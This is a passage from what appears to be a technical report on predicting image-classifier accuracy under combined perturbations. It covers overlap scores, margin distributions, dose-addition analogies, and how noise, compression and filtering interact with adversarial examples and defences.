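max{0, ½ × [(R₂(m1) − R₂(standard)) / (R₂(m2) − R₂(standard)) + (R₁(m2) − R₁(standard)) / (R₁(m1) − R₁(standard))]}.

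In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise five broad groups of animals. The standard network had robustness scores of 0.61 under defocus blur and 0.80 under zoom blur. Training with defocus blur raised these to 0.98 and 0.94, and training with zoom blur raised them to 0.89 and 0.98. Defocus training therefore gave 0.14 of the 0.18 improvement on zoom blur that zoom training gave, and zoom training gave 0.28 of the 0.37 improvement on defocus blur that defocus training gave. The average of these two fractions is an overlap score of 0.77. The same calculation gives 1.00 for Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise. Both overlap scores were calculated for this text.

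In 2021, Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet classes and two architectures. The two architectures gave very similar results. The three types of noise overlapped strongly, and all the corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlapped significantly. Two corruptions from outside ImageNet-C, a plain border and a plain square covering part of the picture, did not overlap with any of its 15.

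These results do not establish whether a fixed model fails on the same images under different corruptions. Suppose a standard network labels all of 1,000 clean images correctly, 800 under blur and 800 under noise, and training on either corruption makes it right on all 1,000 under each. The overlap score is 1. If blur and noise caused the original network to fail on the same 200 images, it would label 800 correctly under both corruptions applied separately. If they caused it to fail on 200 different images each, that number would be 600. Independent failures would give 640, so a perfect overlap score is compatible with either positive or negative dependence. Failures can also coincide when the overlap score is low. Small objects might fail both under noise and behind a covering square, even though training on noise does not help with covered objects.

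The floor at zero also hides cases where training on one perturbation makes a network worse on another. In the 2019 experiment, Laugros and colleagues trained a network on images altered by projected gradient descent, an adversarial attack that works in repeated small steps. Its robustness score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 under noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 under blur, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 under reduced contrast and from 0.94 to 0.87 under changed brightness. The average over ten common perturbations stayed at 0.85. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that both adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise made a model much worse on fog and contrast. These trade-offs are between differently trained models, so they don't imply that any one model tends to fail in fog on the images it classifies correctly under noise.

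### When either perturbation is enough

Dependence is strongest when two perturbations cause the network to misclassify exactly the same images. If blur alone and noise alone each cause errors on the same half of the initially correct images, and the two don't interact, the network still classifies the other half correctly when both are applied. Multiplying the two fractions would give only a quarter.

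The same idea matters when working out which corruption caused a failure. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (Sobolewski, Parashar et al., 2026) studies policies that control robots from camera images and written instructions, so success means completing a task rather than labeling an image correctly. Each policy ran in simulation for 100 episodes under each of six visual corruptions and each of the 15 possible pairs, plus 200 episodes with no corruption.

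The OpenVLA policy failed 85% of the time under altered lighting and 96% of the time under a changed viewpoint. Using a model they had trained to predict failures, Sobolewski and colleagues estimated that when both changes were present, correcting only the lighting would reduce the risk of failure by 0.04, correcting only the viewpoint by 0.19, and correcting both by 0.86. The measured reduction from correcting both was 0.85. An engineer who tried one correction at a time might wrongly conclude that neither change mattered much.

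In these results, the benefits of single corrections can't be added together, but that is not evidence against the product rule. The measured reduction of 0.85 means that OpenVLA must succeed at least 85% of the time without corruption. Its success rates are 15% with altered lighting and 4% with a changed viewpoint, so the normalised product is below 1%. By this report's calculation, the product rule therefore predicts gains of about 3 points from correcting the lighting, 14 from correcting the viewpoint and at least 84 from correcting both. The minimum rule predicts 4% success under both perturbations, and 100 episodes are too few to distinguish that reliably from the product rule's prediction.

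The other policy tested in simulation, π0.5, was sensitive mainly to blur, and the effects of combined perturbations on it were mostly additive. This is also compatible with multiplication, because the additive rule and the normalised product give nearly the same result when one of the two perturbations does little harm.

### Which way the product errs

Positive dependence alone makes the product rule underestimate robustness to the combined perturbations. The pair then counts as antagonistic even though neither perturbation undoes any of the other's damage. Harmful interaction can cancel or outweigh this effect, as in the earlier example, where dependence added 56 images and interaction removed 90.

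Dependence can also be negative, if the perturbations damage different features and the model relies on different features for different images. Suppose a model recognises half of its images mainly by texture and half mainly by outline. Noise obscures texture, so the texture images survive it with probability 0.5 and the outline images with probability 0.9. A warp that bends outlines reverses these probabilities. Average survival is 0.7 under each perturbation, but every image has a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance of surviving both. The covariance is −0.04, so multiplying the averages (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) overestimates joint survival.

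*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) shows mathematically how such a conflict can arise. In its simplified setting, an image has one especially informative feature, which a small shift can move to any of N positions (49 for shifts of up to three pixels). A classifier that relies on this feature can resist small changes to pixel values, but a shift can defeat it by hiding the feature among the others. A classifier that ignores those N positions can resist the shifts but is vulnerable to the pixel changes. Because the conflict is between two classifiers, it would produce negative dependence within one classifier only if that classifier relied on the feature for some images and not for others.

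In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to program versions that teams write by deliberately different methods. They found that such versions could in theory fail together less often than if they failed independently. This would help a backup system, which needs only one version to work, but it is bad for an image that has to survive both perturbations. In the texture and outline example, 5% of images fail under both perturbations when each is applied separately, compared with 9% under independence, but 50% fail under exactly one, compared with 42%. In total, 55% of images fail under at least one perturbation, compared with 51% under independence.

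Negative dependence could also arise because a model favours certain labels when its predictions are uncertain. In the CIFAR-10 test in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, the ResNet-56 mislabelled many noisy images as one class, and its accuracy on images that did belong to that class was strikingly high. The model tends to classify those images correctly under noise because it favours their label, even when they are hard to recognise. If its accuracy on them is below average under some other corruption, they lower the covariance.

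The tendency for the same inputs to fail under different perturbations can also be too weak to matter much. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which studied text classifiers, found that different attack methods succeeded on different sets of examples. A detector trained to recognise examples vulnerable to one method did not work for another, although it had some success identifying the most robust examples across methods. The paper attributes the inconsistency to the methods' different limits on how they may change a text, since an example that is easy to break under one limit may be hard to break under another.

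## How disturbances accumulate against an image's margin

Besides dependence, the product rule's error comes from interaction, the effect of adding one perturbation to an image that another has already damaged. The simplest model of interaction gives each image a margin, which is how much disturbance the image can take before the network's answer changes. Each perturbation uses up the same amount of margin on every image, and the amounts add. For example, if blur uses 2 and noise uses 4, an image with a margin of 5 can take either one alone, but together they use 6 and the network's answer changes.

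Let S(d) be the share of initially correctly classified images with a margin above d. If blur uses up a of the margin and noise uses up b, the share that stays correctly classified is S(a) under blur alone, S(b) under noise alone, and S(a + b) under both.

Both assumptions behind the product rule are false in this model. Every image that survives the harsher perturbation also survives the milder one, so dependence is as strong as it can be, and the minimum rule correctly gives the share of images that survive each perturbation when applied alone. Interaction lowers joint survival because some of those images don't have enough margin for both perturbations together. The distribution of margins determines whether the product is too high or too low.

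### When the errors cancel

The product rule is exact if S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b). Suppose this holds for all a and b. Setting b = a gives S(2a) = S(a)², and repeating the step gives S(na) = S(a)^n for any whole number n. With a = 1/n, this becomes S(1/n) = S(1)^(1/n), so S(d) = S(1)^d for every fraction d. As S never rises when d grows, the same formula must hold for all the values in between. Writing λ for −ln S(1),

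S(d) = e^(−λd).

This is the exponential distribution, the only distribution of margins that makes the product right for every pair of severities, although others can make it right for a particular pair. With this distribution, the images that survive blur have the same distribution of remaining margins as the whole set had at the start, so noise removes the same share of them as it would of unblurred images.

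The table shows results for other distributions. In every row, one perturbation alone leaves 80% of the images correct and the other leaves 60%, so the product rule predicts 48%. The figures were calculated from the model for this text.

| Distribution of margins | S(d) | Joint survival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−d) | 48.0% | Product exact |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 − d | 40.0% | Synergy |
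| Bell-shaped, mean 1, standard deviation 0.3 | S-shaped curve | 1.3% | Extreme synergy |
| Heavy-tailed | 1/(1 + d) | 52.2% | Antagonism |
| Half fragile, half sturdy | ½e^(−4d) + ½e^(−d/4) | 53.5% | Antagonism |

With uniform margins, the perturbations use 0.2 and 0.4, for a total of 0.6, so 40% of the images survive both. The additive rule also predicts 40%, and it always gives the correct result for uniform margins until the total exceeds 1. The images that survive the milder perturbation have an average margin of 0.4 left, compared with 0.5 for the full set before any perturbation, so the harsher one removes a larger share of them than it would of the full set.

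With heavy-tailed margins, the two perturbations use up 0.25 and 0.667 units of margin, so 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.667), or 52.2%, of images survive both. Here the milder perturbation removes mostly fragile images, so the survivors have more margin left on average than a fresh set. The mixed population in the last row behaves similarly.

The bell-shaped case is so extreme because nearly all the images have similar margins. The perturbations use 0.75 and 0.92 units of margin. Most images can survive either one alone, but very few have the margin above 1.67 needed to survive both. Without interaction, at least 40% of the images would survive both. Far fewer do, so in this case the accuracies alone would establish an interaction.

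### Ageing machines and repeated doses

Reliability engineers study the same inequality, with time in place of disturbance. *The NWU ageing property of the gamma-gamma distribution* (Baricz, Prabhu K and colleagues, 2026) defines a lifetime as "new better than used" if S(x + y)/S(x) is never above S(y), so something that has already lasted x years is no more likely to last another y than a new one is to last y. If the inequality is reversed, the lifetime is "new worse than used". For margins, new better than used means synergy or an exact product, and new worse than used means antagonism or an exact product.

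If the logarithm of S(d), plotted against d, curves downwards, the distribution is new better than used. If it curves upwards, the distribution is new worse than used. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the uniform, normal and logistic distributions among those with a downward curve, and shows that an equal mixture of two such distributions can lose the property. Mixing easy and hard images can similarly turn synergy into antagonism.

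Baricz and colleagues prove that the product of two independent positive quantities is new worse than used if either quantity is. So if an image's margin were an exponential quantity multiplied by an independent factor, such as the size of the object, the product rule would never be too optimistic. They also identify distributions that are neither new better nor new worse than used. If margins followed such a distribution, the same two corruptions could be synergistic at some severities and antagonistic at others.

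Toxicologists know the additive-margin model as dose addition, or Loewe additivity. Howard and Webster (2012), in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology*, describe older studies in which an animal responds once the dose exceeds its own tolerance, which corresponds to an image's margin. Loewe additivity can be stated as a formula, given in *Additive Dose Response Models*. If a dose X of one drug and a dose Y of another produce the same response when given alone, any mixture of x and y with

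x/X + y/Y = 1

should produce that response too. Perturbations satisfy this if the margin they use is proportional to their strength. For example, half the blur plus half the noise would then do as much damage as either at full strength.

Under Bliss independence, each image instead has one margin for blur and a separate, unrelated margin for noise, so blur does not reduce the margin for noise. The choice between Loewe and Bliss for a pair of corruptions therefore depends on whether both reduce the same margin.

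Under dose addition, several doses that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Howard and Webster describe an experiment that exposed yeast cultures to eight oestrogen-like chemicals, each at a dose that had very little effect alone. The mixture's effect was about 20 times the sum of the separate effects, and dose addition predicted it accurately. The same would happen to a classifier with the bell-shaped margins in the table. Five corruptions that each used 0.3 would separately leave 99% of images correct. Together they would leave only 5% correct, while the product rule would predict 95%.

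The contrast is clearest in a sham experiment, where a drug is combined with itself. In a simulated example from *Analysis of drug combinations* (Foucquier and Guedj, 2015), one dose has an effect of 25%. Bliss's formula predicts an effect of about 43% for two doses, but the drug's own dose-effect curve gives 91%. Foucquier and Guedj note that Bliss's formula assumes exponential dose-effect curves. This is the same condition as exponential margins.

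Twarog, Connelly and Shelat (2020), in *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations*, measured how the error of Bliss's formula depends on the steepness of the dose-response curve. They used the Hill function, a standard curve in which the share surviving a dose d is 1/(1 + (d/K)^n), where K is the dose that halves survival and a larger n makes the curve steeper. They simulated drugs combined with themselves, so that dose addition was correct by construction, and compared the results with the predictions of Bliss's formula. The average deviation was −10.3% for n = 0.5, which would count as antagonism, and +2.8% for n = 4, which would count as synergy.

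The same pattern appeared in 22,410 real drug combinations tested on cancer cells. The steeper the two drugs' dose-response curves, the more synergistic the pair looked by Bliss's formula, with a correlation of 0.57. Some of those interactions may have been genuine, but the correlation was in the direction predicted by the simulations.

The heavy-tailed row in the table is a Hill curve with n = 1. For steeper curves, whether a pair of corruptions looks synergistic or antagonistic can depend on their severity. When two equal doses add, the product rule is exact only if each dose alone leaves a share of 1/(2^n − 1) (calculated for this text). With n = 2, the pair looks synergistic if each dose leaves more than one third and antagonistic if each leaves less. A study that tested only severe corruptions could therefore reach the opposite conclusion to one that tested mild ones, even with the same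 model and images.

Dose addition can also fail for a whole population even when it holds for each individual. Howard and Webster point out that this can happen if the population contains two types of individual that differ in their sensitivity to the two agents. A test set could have the same problem if some images were sensitive mainly to blur and others mainly to noise.

### Why random noise is different

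Random noise changes an image's margin by a different amount with each draw, and two independent draws can partly cancel. Gaussian noise adds a random number from a normal distribution to each pixel. When an image receives two independent Gaussian noises, their variances add, so two noises with a standard deviation of 1 are equivalent to one with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, rather than 2.

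Consider an image one unit from a flat boundary between the right answer and a wrong one. Only the component of the noise toward the boundary matters, and here it is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The image is still classified correctly if this component is below 1, which has a probability of 0.841. For two such independent noises, the product rule predicts 0.841² = 0.708. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the true probability is 0.760, which is higher than predicted and makes the pair antagonistic. Adding the standard deviations would have given 0.691 and led to the wrong conclusion that the pair is slightly synergistic.

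The result reverses for images further from the boundary. At a distance of three units, each noise alone causes an error 0.13% of the time. The product rule predicts an error rate of 0.27% under both noises together, but the true rate is 1.7%, about six times as high. For two equal noises and one image, the reversal occurs where the survival probability under each noise alone is about 91% (calculated for this text).

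A better way to predict accuracy under two noises is to calculate their combined strength and look up the accuracy at that strength on a severity curve, which plots a model's accuracy against the strength of one corruption. Noises with standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine into one with a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5, so the prediction is the accuracy measured at 5. Two Gaussian blurs combine the same way, with blur width in place of standard deviation, and brightness shifts add. These rules are exact only if no pixel reaches the limits of its range, because cutting off extreme values changes the result.

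The variances of independent noises add, so the product rule is exact for them if survival falls exponentially with variance, S = e^(−kσ²), where σ is the standard deviation. Plotted against σ², log S is a straight line, but plotted against σ it bends downwards, so the graphical test for synergy works only on a scale where the two amounts add. ImageNet-C's severity levels are not such a scale, because applying a level-2 corruption twice need not be equivalent to applying it once at level 4.

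Because noise is random, each image also has a probability of failure at a given strength. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports this probability for each CIFAR-10 test image, using models trained on noise. Most images had many errors around them, so the lower accuracy in noise did not come from just a few fragile ones. Dividing images into those that always survive and those that always fail would not capture this.

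### Directions, sensitivity and lost information

The additive model also assumes that both perturbations push an image towards the same part of the boundary. Suppose instead that blur moves an image one unit to the right in the space of possible inputs, and a colour shift moves it one unit up. Together they move it to the point (1, 1). The outcome depends on the shape of the region in which the model gives the right answer:

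- If the boundary is the straight line x + y = 1.5, the image survives each perturbation alone but fails under both.
- If the region is a square that extends 1.5 units in each direction, the image survives both. The two perturbations have separate margins, as in the picture for Bliss independence.
- If the region is a circle with a radius of 1.5, the image has moved √2 = 1.41 units and just survives.
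- If the boundary is the curve xy = 0.5, the image survives any amount of either perturbation alone but fails under both.

Real boundaries have thousands of dimensions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance to the boundary from 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary, then the nearest one at right angles to the first, and so on for dozens of directions. They also measured the distance in random directions between these. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so the boundary stayed close throughout a large space around each image.

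If the boundary is about equally far away in all these directions, perturbations at right angles combine as in the circle, so amounts of 3 and 4 use up 5 units of margin instead of 7. Paiton and colleagues did not test combined corruptions, so this is an inference from the measured distances. They also looked for the most damaging directions, and blur or fog may push images in other directions.

They found curvature both towards and away from the image at every boundary point they examined. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter and moved them further away, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture or the accuracy on clean images. Two models with the same clean accuracy could therefore respond differently to the same pair of perturbations. Curvature also limits how far the flat-boundary calculation for noise applies. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi (2016)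 derived curvature-dependent bounds on robustness to random and partly random noise.

A perturbation's direction can matter much more than its size. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) kept the length of a perturbation fixed and gradually turned it from a random direction to an adversarial one, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On average, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the path between the two. Most images tolerated random perturbations of that length, and only a small group was close enough to a decision boundary to be vulnerable to them. The margin measured in one direction may therefore be a poor guide to the damage a perturbation does in another.

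A perturbation can also change the model's sensitivity to the next one. If blur multiplies the effect of noise by r, joint survival becomes S(a + rb). In the table's exponential case, joint survival exactly equaled the product, 48%. If the milder perturbation makes the model 1.5 times as sensitive to the harsher one, joint survival falls to 0.8 × 0.6^1.5, or 37%. An r below 1 would raise it above 48%.

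Perturbations can also remove the information needed to identify an object. Suppose a model can recognise a bird from either its colours or its outline. Accuracy may stay high if only the colours are removed or only the outline is distorted. Doing both leaves neither cue, so accuracy can fall to chance even though the product rule predicts a high figure. The opposite happens if two perturbations remove the same information. Once a heavy blur has removed all fine detail, compression that discards such detail can do little further harm, and joint accuracy stays close to the accuracy under blur alone.

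### Measured margins and severity curves

The exponential condition, the noise calculation and the examples of boundary shapes are mathematical results that hold under stated assumptions. Applying them requires knowing the margins and severity curves of real classifiers.

Minimum-norm adversarial attacks are one way to measure margins. They search for the smallest change to an image that makes the model err, and the size of that change is an estimate of the margin. The estimate can only be too high, because an attack may miss a smaller change that would have worked. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots, for each size d, the share of images whose smallest successful change is larger than d. Dividing that share by clean accuracy gives S(d).

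Their curves for different models fall at different rates and sometimes cross. When they changed the attack size used to rank models, 17 defended CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under one standard measure of size. The shape of S(d) therefore varies between models, and a finding of synergy for one model may not hold for another.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* found that, for classifiers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the sizes of the smallest successful changes followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with a spike at zero for images the model already got wrong. Normalising by clean accuracy removes the spike. If disturbances add, the remaining bell shape implies synergy, as in the third row of the table above.

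The paper's tests of purifiers allow a rough check of the product rule. A purifier is a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that cleans each image before classification and so shrinks any disturbance. With one type of purifier, the classifier kept 43.0% accuracy under attack when 0.177 of a small disturbance got through, and 3.5% when 0.355 got through. Since the second disturbance is about twice the first, the product rule would put accuracy at the second setting at 0.43² = 18.5% or higher, whatever the clean accuracy (calculated for this text). The measured 3.5% is far lower, as bell-shaped margins would predict. The comparison is imperfect because the two settings can differ in clean accuracy, and the researchers measured the shrinkage on random noise instead of on the attacks.

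Severity curves for natural corruptions are less uniform. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares accuracy with how widely the perturbed versions of an image spread in a model's internal representation. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the spread increased. A linear decline corresponds to uniform margins, so the additive rule would be right if the spreads of two perturbations added. But the losses were modest (glass blur, for example, lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4% in one test), and most smooth curves look straight over a short range.

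Over a wider range, S-shaped curves are common. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) fits logistic curves to the accuracy of models that match different pictures of the same subject. The main parameter is the perturbation strength that halves a model's unperturbed accuracy. The logarithm of a logistic curve that falls to zero always bends downwards, so two corruptions would be synergistic if their strengths added along the curve's horizontal axis. If the curve levels off above zero, for instance because of lucky guesses, severe pairs can be antagonistic.

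*Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) examines how abruptly accuracy falls in 285 combinations of a visual system and an experiment. The abruptness varied with both the system and the type of corruption. One measure of a system's behaviour was associated with more abrupt losses under noise but smoother losses under other manipulations of the image signal. An accuracy curve measured for one type of corruption may therefore be a poor substitute for the curve for another type.

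Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, fitted Gompertz functions, which are asymmetric S-shaped curves, to the errors of small fully connected networks under Gaussian noise. They used five datasets, of which only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, consists of images. For MNIST and the two other classification datasets, their error measure was the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. For the remaining two, where the networks predicted a quantity, it was the mean squared error. They estimated a level that the error would stay below with 95% probability and divided it by the error without noise. The fitted curve has the form

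low + (high − low) × exp(−exp(−k(σ − σ₀))),

where σ is the strength of the noise, σ₀ is where the error rises fastest, and k sets the steepness. In every dataset, the curve explained more than 99% of the variation. Levene and Harris describe three stages: errors grow slowly at first, then rapidly, and finally level off once noise has made the predictions meaningless.

The MNIST curves show how much the rule for adding noise matters, though they can't be used as S(d), because the Brier score also changes when a model becomes less confident without changing its answer. With noise on every pixel, the fitted curve gives an error of 3.2 times the noise-free level at a strength of 0.2. Two independent noises of that strength combine to a strength of 0.283, where the curve gives 6.2 times. Adding the standard deviations instead would give a strength of 0.4 and an error of 11.9 times, almost double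 the error at 0.283 (all three error figures were calculated for this report from the published parameters).

The fit is less reliable for very weak noise. At zero noise the error ratio should be 1, but the same MNIST curve gives 0.63 despite its excellent overall fit. The product and additive rules also differ least when the noise is weak, so small errors in the curve could easily change which rule appears correct.

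## Perturbations that cancel, and the order in which they are applied

Two perturbations can also undo each other. Darkening a photograph by 40 brightness levels and then brightening it by 40 restores the original if no pixel reaches the end of its range. Joint accuracy then equals clean accuracy. With c = 0.90 and A = B = 0.70, the normalised product is 54.4%, but joint accuracy is 90%.

The normalised product cannot predict cancellation, because it never exceeds the lower of the two single-perturbation accuracies unless one perturbation raises accuracy on its own. The additive-margin model cannot predict it either, because in that model a second perturbation can only reduce the margin further.

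Perturbations can cancel without an attacker. In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) imitated the effects of printing and scanning on MNIST's handwritten digits. They shifted each digit one pixel to the right, added noise, blurred it, and then cropped it slightly and stretched it back to full size. The shift alone lowered a small network's accuracy from 98.96% to 94.95%, and each of the other changes alone lowered it by at most 0.6 points. With all four changes, accuracy was 97.66%, higher than the normalised product of 94.1% (calculated for this text). The network must therefore have misclassified at least 271 of the 10,000 digits under the shift alone but classified them correctly under all four changes. It had misclassified only 104 of the unaltered digits, so chance corrections of those can't account for all 271. Perhaps the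 cropping and stretching partly reversed the shift.

### Destroying an adversarial pattern

Adversarial perturbations are often easy to cancel because the attacker designs them for the exact original pixels. The fast gradient sign method, for example, computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel in that direction by the same small amount, ε. Blur averages neighbouring changes, some up and some down. Compression discards fine detail, and cropping and resizing move the pattern away from the pixels it was made for.

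Several groups measured this in 2016, using attacks that did not account for a later transformation. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the destruction rate, d. It is the share of images that the network labels correctly again after the transformation, among those it labels correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack.

The destruction rate shows what the product rule leaves out. Let a be the share of initially correct images that survive the attack alone, and t the share of those survivors that are still correct after the transformation. The share that survives both is then

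a × t + (1 − a) × d.

The product rule has only the first term, with t replaced by the transformation's survival rate on unattacked images, so it leaves out images that recover.

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and attacked ImageNet pictures, photographed the printouts with a phone, and classified the photographs with Inception v3. Besides the fast method, they used two attacks that take many small steps. The "basic iterative" attack moves the image away from the correct label, and the "least-likely class" attack moves it towards the label to which the network gives the lowest probability. The table gives some of their results for randomly chosen images, with ε measured in brightness levels out of 255, along with products calculated for this report.

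| Attack | Clean | Photo only | Attack only | Normalised product | Attack, then photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, ε = 16 | 85.3% | 79.8% | 36.3% | 34.0% | 36.4% |
| Fast, ε = 4 | 77.5% | 72.5% | 33.3% | 31.2% | 52.9% |
| Basic iterative, ε = 16 | 81.4% | 72.9% | 28.4% | 25.4% | 49.0% |
| Least-likely class, ε = 16 | 79.4% | 71.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 60.0% |

Each row comes from about 100 images, so the sampling error is around five percentage points. The product is about right for the strong fast attack, which had a destruction rate of only 12.5%, but it is useless as an estimate for the least-likely class attack, which had a rate of 72.2%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which a camera destroys more easily.

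A second set of photographs used only images that the network had labelled correctly when clean and confidently mislabelled after the attack, so the product is zero. Measured accuracy on photographs of the attacked images ranged from 5.1% for the fast attack with ε = 16 to 93.1% for the least-likely class attack with ε = 2. In the latter case, accuracy on photographs of the clean images was 92.2%, so the camera had removed practically all of the attack's effect.

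The kind of transformation also matters. In tests on 1,000 images with ε = 16, changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks. A brightness change shifts all pixel values together, so it preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels and therefore most of the adversarial pattern.

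*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) varied the attack's size instead. The study attacked ImageNet's validation images with the fast method and then compressed them at JPEG quality 75. Its classifier, OverFeat, was 58% accurate on clean images.

| Attack size (ε) | Attack only | Attack, then JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
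| 10 | 9% | 17% |

The normalised product cannot exceed the figures in the middle column unless compression alone raises accuracy above 58%. Compression recovered 71% of the lost accuracy for the smallest attack but only 16% for the largest (calculated for this report).

Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have helped. They took the changes that compression made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels, and added them back to the attacked image. With ε = 1, the shuffled changes lowered accuracy from 23% to 7%, whereas compression raised it to 48%. Whether the second perturbation undid the attack or added to it therefore depended on its direction.

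They proposed that adversarial patterns point away from the set of images that JPEG compression can produce, so compressing an image again returns it to that set, but they said they did not yet understand the effect. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the recovery mainly to the loss of fine, high-frequency detail. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) points out that stronger compression also lowers accuracy on clean images.

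Graese and colleagues found large recoveries in accuracy on MNIST too. Their fast-method attack increased ε only until the network made an error, so accuracy started at 0% and each digit was just past the decision boundary. Noise raised accuracy to 28.4%, blur to 58.6%, the one-pixel shift to 65.3%, and cropping and resizing to 78.3%. Turning every pixel fully black or white raised it to 99.2%, because MNIST digits are almost black and white already, so this nearly restores the originals.

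They concluded from such results that adversarial examples posed little threat to systems that read handwriting. They also considered a car's camera that records 30 frames of a traffic sign. Assuming that the network gets each attacked frame right 90% of the time and that errors are independent, they put the chance of 15 errors at about one in a million. But successive frames show the same sign with the same pattern on it, so the errors are unlikely to be independent, and multiplying probabilities could greatly understate the risk.

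This protection shrinks when the attacker includes the transformation in the search for a pattern. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that patterns built to withstand Gaussian noise also withstood rotation, blur and JPEG compression better than ordinary patterns.

### Noise and filtering together

If one perturbation can weaken an attack, two might weaken it more. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, tested Gaussian noise combined with a bilateral filter, a blur that keeps edges sharp by giving less weight to neighbouring pixels of very different brightness or colour. They trained EfficientNet-B0 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with noise, the filter, both or neither as a first processing step, and kept the same step during testing.

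The table shows accuracy under five attacks. The L∞ attack limits the change to each pixel, the L2 attack limits the overall size of the change, and the EoT attack accounts for randomness in the defence. The "gains added" column, calculated from the published gains, shows what the accuracy would be if the separate improvements added up.

| Attack | Neither | Filter | Noise | Gains added | Noise, then filter | Filter, then noise |
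|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 3.5% | 10.0% | 22.8% | 29.3% | 33.9% | 30.8% |
| L∞ | 0.2% | 1.0% | 25.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 28.1% |
| EoT | 0.2% | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.0% | 18.9% | 15.1% |
| L2 | 1.3% | 11.9% | 49.6% | 60.2% | 58.5% | 54.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% | 42.9% | 47.2% | 41.8% |

When noise was applied before the filter, the combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains for every attack except L2. Under the L∞ attack, for instance, the filter added 0.8 points, noise added 25.3, and the two together added 36.3.

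The normalised product doesn't work for these figures, because each defence raises accuracy and the ratios are above 1. If the starting accuracy under the L2 attack is taken as 1.3%, the product predicts an accuracy of 454%. Multiplying the error rates gives a better comparison. This assumes that each defence independently corrects a share of the images that would be misclassified under the attack. By this report's calculation, the predicted accuracies are 28.0%, 26.1%, 12.9%, 55.0% and 42.9%, in the order of the table. When noise is applied first, the measured accuracy is higher than predicted in all five cases.

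On clean images, the two perturbations together reduced accuracy less than the product rule predicts. Accuracy was 74.5% with neither, 69.0% with the filter alone and 68.5% with noise alone, which gives a normalised product of 63.4%. Measured accuracy with both, applying noise first, was 67.9%. However, all these comparisons are between separately trained networks, so they reflect what each network learned from its own kind of input as well as any interaction between the perturbations within a single image.

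Stalder and colleagues give a geometric explanation. Among all the changes to an image x that are no larger than the attacker's budget, r, those that lead to a wrong answer occupy a volume V. They ask what shape V must have for an attack to get past each defence.

An idealised filter leaves clean images unchanged and shrinks any deviation from them. If a small attack a is added to a clean image x, the filter's output is approximately x + Ja, where J is a matrix whose eigenvalues (the factors by which it scales different directions) are below 1. For a deviation of a to remain after filtering, the attacker has to start with the larger change J⁻¹a. If the filter halves every deviation and the attack budget r is 8, reaching a misclassified image five units away takes a change of 10, which is over the budget, but reaching one three units away takes only 6. The filter therefore fails if a thin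 region of misclassified images extends close to the clean image.

Noise moves the attacked image in a random direction, which easily pushes it out of a thin filament of wrong answers but not out of a large, round region of them. To beat both defences, the region has to be close to the image and thick, which takes more volume. Extending close enough to the image takes a volume of r(1 − λ)S, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of J and S is the smallest cross-section that the boundary's curvature allows, and only the remaining volume can thicken the region.

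Combining two defences could improve robustness by more than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose the network misclassifies inputs in a thin filament near an image and in a large, round region further away. The attacker can use the filament if the filter is the only defence, and the round region if noise is the only defence. Neither defence helps by itself, but together they block both routes.

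The paper's mathematics sets upper limits on an attack's chance of success but doesn't prove that the gains must be more than additive. The gains were less than additive in a smaller test on Imagenet10, a ten-class set of photographs. Under the L∞ attack, accuracy was 10.9% with neither defence, 27.0% with the filter, 38.2% with noise and 37.9% with noise and then the filter. Stalder and colleagues suspect that each defence alone had already achieved most of the possible improvement.

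### One product for two orders

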